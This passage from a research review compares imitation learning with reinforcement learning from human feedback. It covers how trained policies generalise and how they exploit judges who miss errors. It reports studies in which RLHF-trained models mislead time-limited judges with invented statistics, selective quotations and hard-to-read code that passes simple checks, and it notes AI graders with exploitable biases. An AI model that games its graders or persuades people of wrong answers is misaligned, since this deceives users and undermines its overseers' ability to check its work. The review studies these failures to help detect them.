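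*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of a base model, a BC version and an RL version trained on the same mathematics problems. It used a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of several networks with one shared list of patterns, or features. BC quickly created many new features and dropped many of the base model's, while RL made fewer and more gradual changes. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before training, 30.1% after BC and 76.1% after RL.

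They also looked for features that cause transfer. For each of five general tests, they took the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and found which features were more active in the RL model. Fifty features were more active on all five tests for the smaller model, and 16 for the larger one. Switching these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and strengthening them in the base models let the base models answer 13% to 56% correctly.

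These percentages exaggerate the features' importance. The RL model had answered all the selected questions correctly and the base model had failed them all, so a disturbance could only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. If a model's first answer to a four-option question is wrong, switching to another option at random is right a third of the time. The larger effects are still well above a third, and suggest that the base model often had the knowledge it needed and RL made it easier to use.

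### What should hold for learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with verifiable rewards. Every RL policy discussed after Kirk and colleagues' experiments learned from a program that checked its answers, and Ren and colleagues used such a program to select demonstrations. A reward model trained on people's preferences is less accurate, and the policy can exploit it, so the findings apply to RL from human preferences only where their explanation doesn't depend on an exact reward.

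The benefit of fresh samples should carry over best, because it comes from who wrote the training texts. The policy may not stay as close to its starting point, however, when the reward is learned. Training with a right-or-wrong reward stops changing the policy once all its answers are right, but a reward model can nearly always give some other summary a slightly higher score. The policy therefore keeps moving for as long as training continues, and Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policies moved a very long way. The KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, but with a learned reward, the penalty or early stopping is probably what keeps the policy close to its starting point.

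Preference training has caused forgetting. Chen and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers reported this, and that researchers call it an "alignment tax". Training on fresh samples did not fully preserve Llama 2's ability to write rhyming verse. If few prompts call for an ability, or the reward model doesn't score it highly, the policy can lose it even when it trains on its own outputs.

BC's most dramatic failures should be milder in summarising. A program that grades answers gives no credit for "northeast" when the answer should be "slightly left", or for an answer in the wrong format. A reader who gets a news summary in the style of a Reddit post will like it less but can still use it. This may be why Kirk and colleagues found similar drops in performance for BC and RLHF on news, while Chu and colleagues found that BC collapsed on tasks graded by a program.

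RL seems to work with a continuous score as well as a right-or-wrong one. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to translate Swiss laws. The RL reward was the overlap in letter sequences between the model's translation and a reference translation. RL did better than BC on the same data, including on quality measures that were not part of the reward. But they tested the models on more Swiss laws, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement transfers beyond that task.

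A policy trained on a learned reward can carry the reward model's biases over to new inputs. If the reward model favours length, or one way of opening a summary, the policy will probably do the same when it summarises news articles and novels. Kirk and colleagues saw a sign of this when they found that RLHF summaries of unrelated posts were similar to one another.

Hou and colleagues' fix for BC would be hard to copy with human demonstrators because it needs many different solutions to each problem. A model can write these very cheaply, but in the book project, people's summaries of the same passage were too alike to be useful. Long documents will usually have only one human demonstration each, and BC did worse than RL under that condition. A developer could instead use best-of-n fine-tuning, with new samples before each pass. This keeps the examples varied and close to the model's own output,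 but their selection is only as good as the reward model. For whole novels, it may be easier to make new inputs resemble the training inputs, as in the book project, where a policy trained only on the openings of books went on to summarise the rest.

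## When the judges cannot see the mistakes

RLHF depends on people recognising the better output. If they miss a kind of error, the reward model learns to score outputs with that error as highly as correct ones, so training does not discourage it. If the error makes an output more appealing, training encourages it. A BC policy also learns errors from its demonstrators, but BC does not favour the errors that readers overlook.

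### A worked example with hidden errors

Suppose a BC policy writes an accurate summary 60% of the time, one with an obvious error 30% of the time, and one with an error that judges don't notice 10% of the time. Judges give accurate summaries 1 point and obviously wrong ones 0. Judges who merely miss the hidden errors also give those summaries 1 point. Judges who prefer them, perhaps because an invented detail makes the story more vivid, give them 1.5. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum then gives these results:

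| Summaries | BC | Judges miss hidden errors, β = 0.25 | Judges prefer hidden errors, β = 1 | Judges prefer hidden errors, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 85% | 69% | 45% |
| Obvious error | 30% | 1% | 13% | Under 1% |
| Hidden error | 10% | 14% | 19% | 55% |

When judges merely miss the hidden errors, RL still helps a lot, but 95% of the remaining errors are hidden, up from 25%. When judges prefer the hidden errors, light optimisation raises accuracy, but strong optimisation lowers it below the BC policy's, even though the judges find nothing wrong with more than 99% of the summaries.

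This differs from over-optimising a faulty reward model, where people can see the outputs getting worse. In this example the reward model matches the judges' preferences perfectly, so more comparisons from the same judges would not help. More errors are hidden when a task is harder to judge, which weakens the case for optimising judgements.

### Rewarding copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate and repetitive summaries, but did not mention copying. After RL on 60,000 labels without prior BC, their policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also nearly always preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary.

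The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and counted how many made only claims that the source supported.

| Training | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| BC | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| BC, then RL | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RL without BC | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Copying was therefore an effective way to give the labellers the accuracy they had asked for, but this doesn't explain why they liked the human summaries so little. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. Labellers could work faster by looking mainly for copying, because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking a paraphrase. New labels also fed into training continuously, so by the time the researchers identified a poor labeller, the reward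 model might already have learned from that person's choices.

The table is also evidence against imitation. The BC policy paraphrased as its demonstrators did, but it often introduced false statements by swapping names or merging sentences. BC can produce many errors even though it doesn't search for ones that judges miss.

A program can measure copying, but other errors are harder to catch because the judge never sees the evidence that would reveal them. In the book project, labellers compared each higher-level summary only with the model's own lower-level summaries. If one of those had turned an invitation to dance into a marriage proposal, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would have looked accurate. WebGPT's contractors did no research of their own, and Nakano and colleagues warned that the model's citations could make wrong answers look authoritative.

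### A direct test with time-limited judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. The researchers used two tasks with known answers so that they could compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. In one, Llama 2 7B picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for it. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

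Both models first learned by BC, from people's answers and arguments or from correct programs. The researchers then trained them further with PPO, so the experiment compares a BC policy with the same policy after RL. They used three rewards:

- For one version of the question-answering policy, a reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions.
- For another version, a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies to their own prompts.
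- For programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions judged the arguments. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each argument. Ten students who knew Python well judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. The judges did not know which policy had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

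| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RL | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, BC | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate, after RL | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, BC | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after RL | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

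True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

The last two rows cover only the problems that both policies got wrong. Each problem had two possible answers, so both policies argued for the same wrong one, but RL had made the arguments much more persuasive.

When the BC policy argued for a wrong answer, it often contradicted itself, in one case defending one option at the start and the other by the end. The RL policies argued consistently and supported their claims with invented statistics or selective quotations. After RL, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. Some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests. In one example, only the RL policy's program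 misled the judge, although it passed just 26.8% of the official tests and the BC policy's passed 58.3%.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Judges put in no less effort after RL, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the reward, made more errors after RL, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. When they used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled judges far less often, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in RL itself.

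The time limit matters because judges had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. With an hour, they might have caught many of the false claims. But the training judgements behind the task-specific reward were made more carefully, with no time limit, and the resulting policy still misled the judges. Those judgements were of arguments by people and GPT-4, however, so the policy may also have exploited the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text.

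The experiment used small models and simulated human checking to reward programs. It provides strong evidence that RL can raise approval without raising accuracy under these conditions, but the size of the effect could be very different with better models or judges.

Wen and colleagues also tried to find the mistakes with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the RL policy's programs, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

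### What agreement between judges can hide

Developers often assess labels by how often labellers agree. In several projects in this field, labellers agreed 70% to 80% of the time. If two labellers are each right 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 73% of pairs. But labellers also agree when they make the same mistake, so a high rate of agreement can't rule out errors that they both consistently miss.

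Wen and colleagues' programming judges seem to have made similar mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two judges would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. Passing the two easiest tests predicted the judges' verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59. A reward model trained on these verdicts would have learned to prefer programs that pass simple tests.

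Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because it means that some labels are wrong or that the labellers want different things. When labellers agree less, as they did over incoherent summaries in the book project, the reward model has less to learn from, whether or not they all miss the same mistakes.

### Smaller tasks and better-trained labellers

One way to help judges is to break the task into parts, as Wu and colleagues did with novels. A labeller can check a summary of a 600-token passage far more reliably than a summary of a whole book. But some errors appear only when the parts are combined, such as omitting a clue that matters 200 pages later. The programming judges in Wen and colleagues' study also divided their work into small checks, and they approved wrong programs that passed all of them.

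Training labellers closely also helps. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs. On Reddit summaries, the labellers made the same choice as a researcher 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and about 60% between researchers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches to leave time to check quality before training. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and their labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another, so there was little left to gain by making the labellers more like the researchers.

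This addresses the problem in Ziegler and colleagues' project, where labellers and researchers wanted different things, but it cannot remove errors that the researchers also miss.

### Can AI models judge what people find hard to judge?

AI assistance might reveal errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues list several forms, including models that write tests, criticise an answer or debate each other in front of a judge. They note that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

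A model can help only if its own judgement is good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this in *TASTE* on proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

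Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%, but it was 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

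For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs usually gets between 40% and 60% right. Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best at 60%, only slightly better than chance, and the others were all within the range for guessing.

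Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 was already right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions.

The comparison with people has limits. The researchers' scores came after a discussion with a colleague, while each model judged alone. The 77% also applies only to pairs where one expert was confident that one proposal was clearly better. On ordinary pairs, the experts would have done much worse. The test also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

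The models' mistakes were partly systematic. A model's estimate of the probability that one proposal was better than another changed by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two was reversed. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the research question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A policy trained against a judge with this bias could raise its score by echoing the question, without proposing better research.

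Models do much better when experiments give them a measurable result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. TasteVal differs from TASTE in more than having a score, because a model can learn from each experiment in TasteVal but has to judge a plan in advance in TASTE. Still, success at research with measurable results is weak evidence that a model can judge research without them.

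Anthropic gives a related reason for starting to automate safety research on problems with an objective benchmark. Citing Bowkis and colleagues (2026), it warns that on hard-to-supervise tasks, flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors go undetected. A benchmark avoids this reliance on human judgement, but many hard-to-specify tasks have no suitable one.

TASTE tests whether a model can pick the better proposal, not whether it can point out a specific flaw for a person to check. A model that is poor at overall verdicts might still notice that a quotation does not appear in the source. On this evidence, using models to assist human judges is therefore more promising than using them to replace the judges. When a model alone supplies the reward, the policy can exploit that model's blind spots instead of the human judges'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart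 But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, though this is one commentator's impression from use rather than a measurement.

### When to imitate an expert instead

Imitating a trusted expert is safer than training on judges' preferences when the expert can get something right that a judge could not confirm from the output. Someone who has read a whole novel can write an accurate summary of it, but a labeller who has not read it may be unable to tell that summary from a fluent false one. Training on demonstrations lets the developer rely on the expert's knowledge instead of on labellers who compare outputs and must catch whatever errors the policy learns to make.

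Demonstrations are also easier to check because they are a fixed set of texts, which a second expert can read before training to remove the doubtful ones. In RL, the policy keeps generating new outputs during training. Ziegler and colleagues' policies each generated two million samples, and people could read only a small share of them.

Demonstrations, however, usually take longer to produce than comparisons, and for tasks that are hard to judge, the developer needs scarce experts to write them. A policy trained on them will also rarely do better than the experts. In the worked example, a developer who rejected RL altogether would keep a policy that makes errors 40% of the time, although light optimisation would have reduced this to 31%.

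The policy may also imitate the expert's confidence without having the expert's knowledge, and invent facts as a result. Judges can miss its errors too. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, they approved between 30% and 47% of the BC policies' wrong outputs. If the developer uses human ratings to choose the sampling temperature or the final BC policy, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, this reintroduces some selection for pleasing judges, though far less than RL does, because the developer is choosing among only a few policies.

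A developer unsure which method to use can set aside some experts who never supply training labels and give them as much time as they need to check a sample of outputs. If approval rises during RL but these experts find no gain in accuracy, the policy is learning to persuade. Checking 200 outputs from each policy would measure the difference in accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, enough to detect the fall from 60% to 45% in the worked example. This works only for tasks where experts can find the errors given enough time. For a task like choosing between research proposals, where confident experts still disagree after discussion, the developer may be unable to measure accuracy at all, and will also find it harder to know which expert to imitate.
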